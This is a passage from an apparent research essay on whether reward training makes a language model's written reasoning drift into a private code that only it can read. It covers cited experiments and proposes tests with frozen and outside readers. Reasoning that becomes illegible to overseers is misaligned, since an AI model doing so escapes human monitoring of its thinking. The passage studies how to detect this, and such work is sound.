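The first term trains the model as a speaker and the second trains it as a listener. Both act on the same parameters, so each update changes both roles. On this view, reward training on final answers trains a speaker and a listener jointly, and drift in a single model could still come from co-adaptation.

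Some evidence favors this reading. Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different problem of similar length. The probability of its original answer dropped by about 0.6 for the reward-trained Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, so the text does carry information from one role to the other. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing the illegible parts of some models' reasoning considerably harmed their performance, as would be expected if those parts were a private code.

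The analogy is loose because the reader here also sees the problem, whereas in a signaling game only the speaker sees the state. A passage that the reader ignores could drift without any adaptation, because nothing depends on it. Sharing parameters may also protect English. If the two agents in the two-button model shared one parameter, they would start with the same preference, and a model that mostly followed convention would learn to follow it always. Sharing is less simple in a real network, but the weights that read its reasoning must also read the problem, which is in ordinary English.

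Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, built a setup closer to a signaling game, in which the model must answer from its reasoning alone, without seeing the problem. One network acts as both speaker and listener, and training updates both roles directly. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 19.6% to 57.1%.

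The model did not develop a private code. As its reasoning became more useful to itself, it also became more useful to Mistral, Phi and the much weaker GPT-2. On long sums, the untrained model had listed the numbers and given a wrong total, while the trained model wrote out each running total, which is easier for anyone to check. Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about drift. The training penalized departures from the original model's word probabilities, which is a known remedy for drift. Also, if the reasoning ends with the answer in digits, any model can copy the answer, even if the rest reads strangely.

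Viteri and colleagues also tried leaving out the part of the gradient that trains the reader directly. Average accuracy across five tasks was 62.0%, compared with 66.6% for the full method. The writer's updates still change the parameters that the reader uses, so the listener isn't frozen. The comparison covers accuracy, not legibility.

Their set-up would suit a proper test. Start from one pretrained model and train three versions on answers given from the reasoning alone, without the penalty:

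- One network writes and reads, and learns in both roles.
- Two separate copies write and read, and both learn.
- Two separate copies write and read, but the reader stays frozen.

The test would remove the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to people and to several models that took no part in the training. If co-adaptation causes the drift, these outside readers should do worse with the first two versions than with the third when reward is equal. If the third drifts as much, reward training is enough to cause the drift without an adapting reader. The frozen reader should be an ensemble, or the writer may learn to exploit it as Wang and colleagues' speakers did.

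Another check uses saved versions of a model from early and late in an ordinary run, so it needs no new training. Both versions finish truncated reasoning written by the late version and by a person. The late version will probably do better on both because it is better at the task. Suppose it succeeds on 70% of the human reasoning and the early version on 60%, while on the late version's reasoning they succeed on 80% and 50%. The late version's greater skill would account for 10 points of the 30-point gap on its own reasoning, and the other 20 would be evidence that it had adapted as a reader to its own writing.
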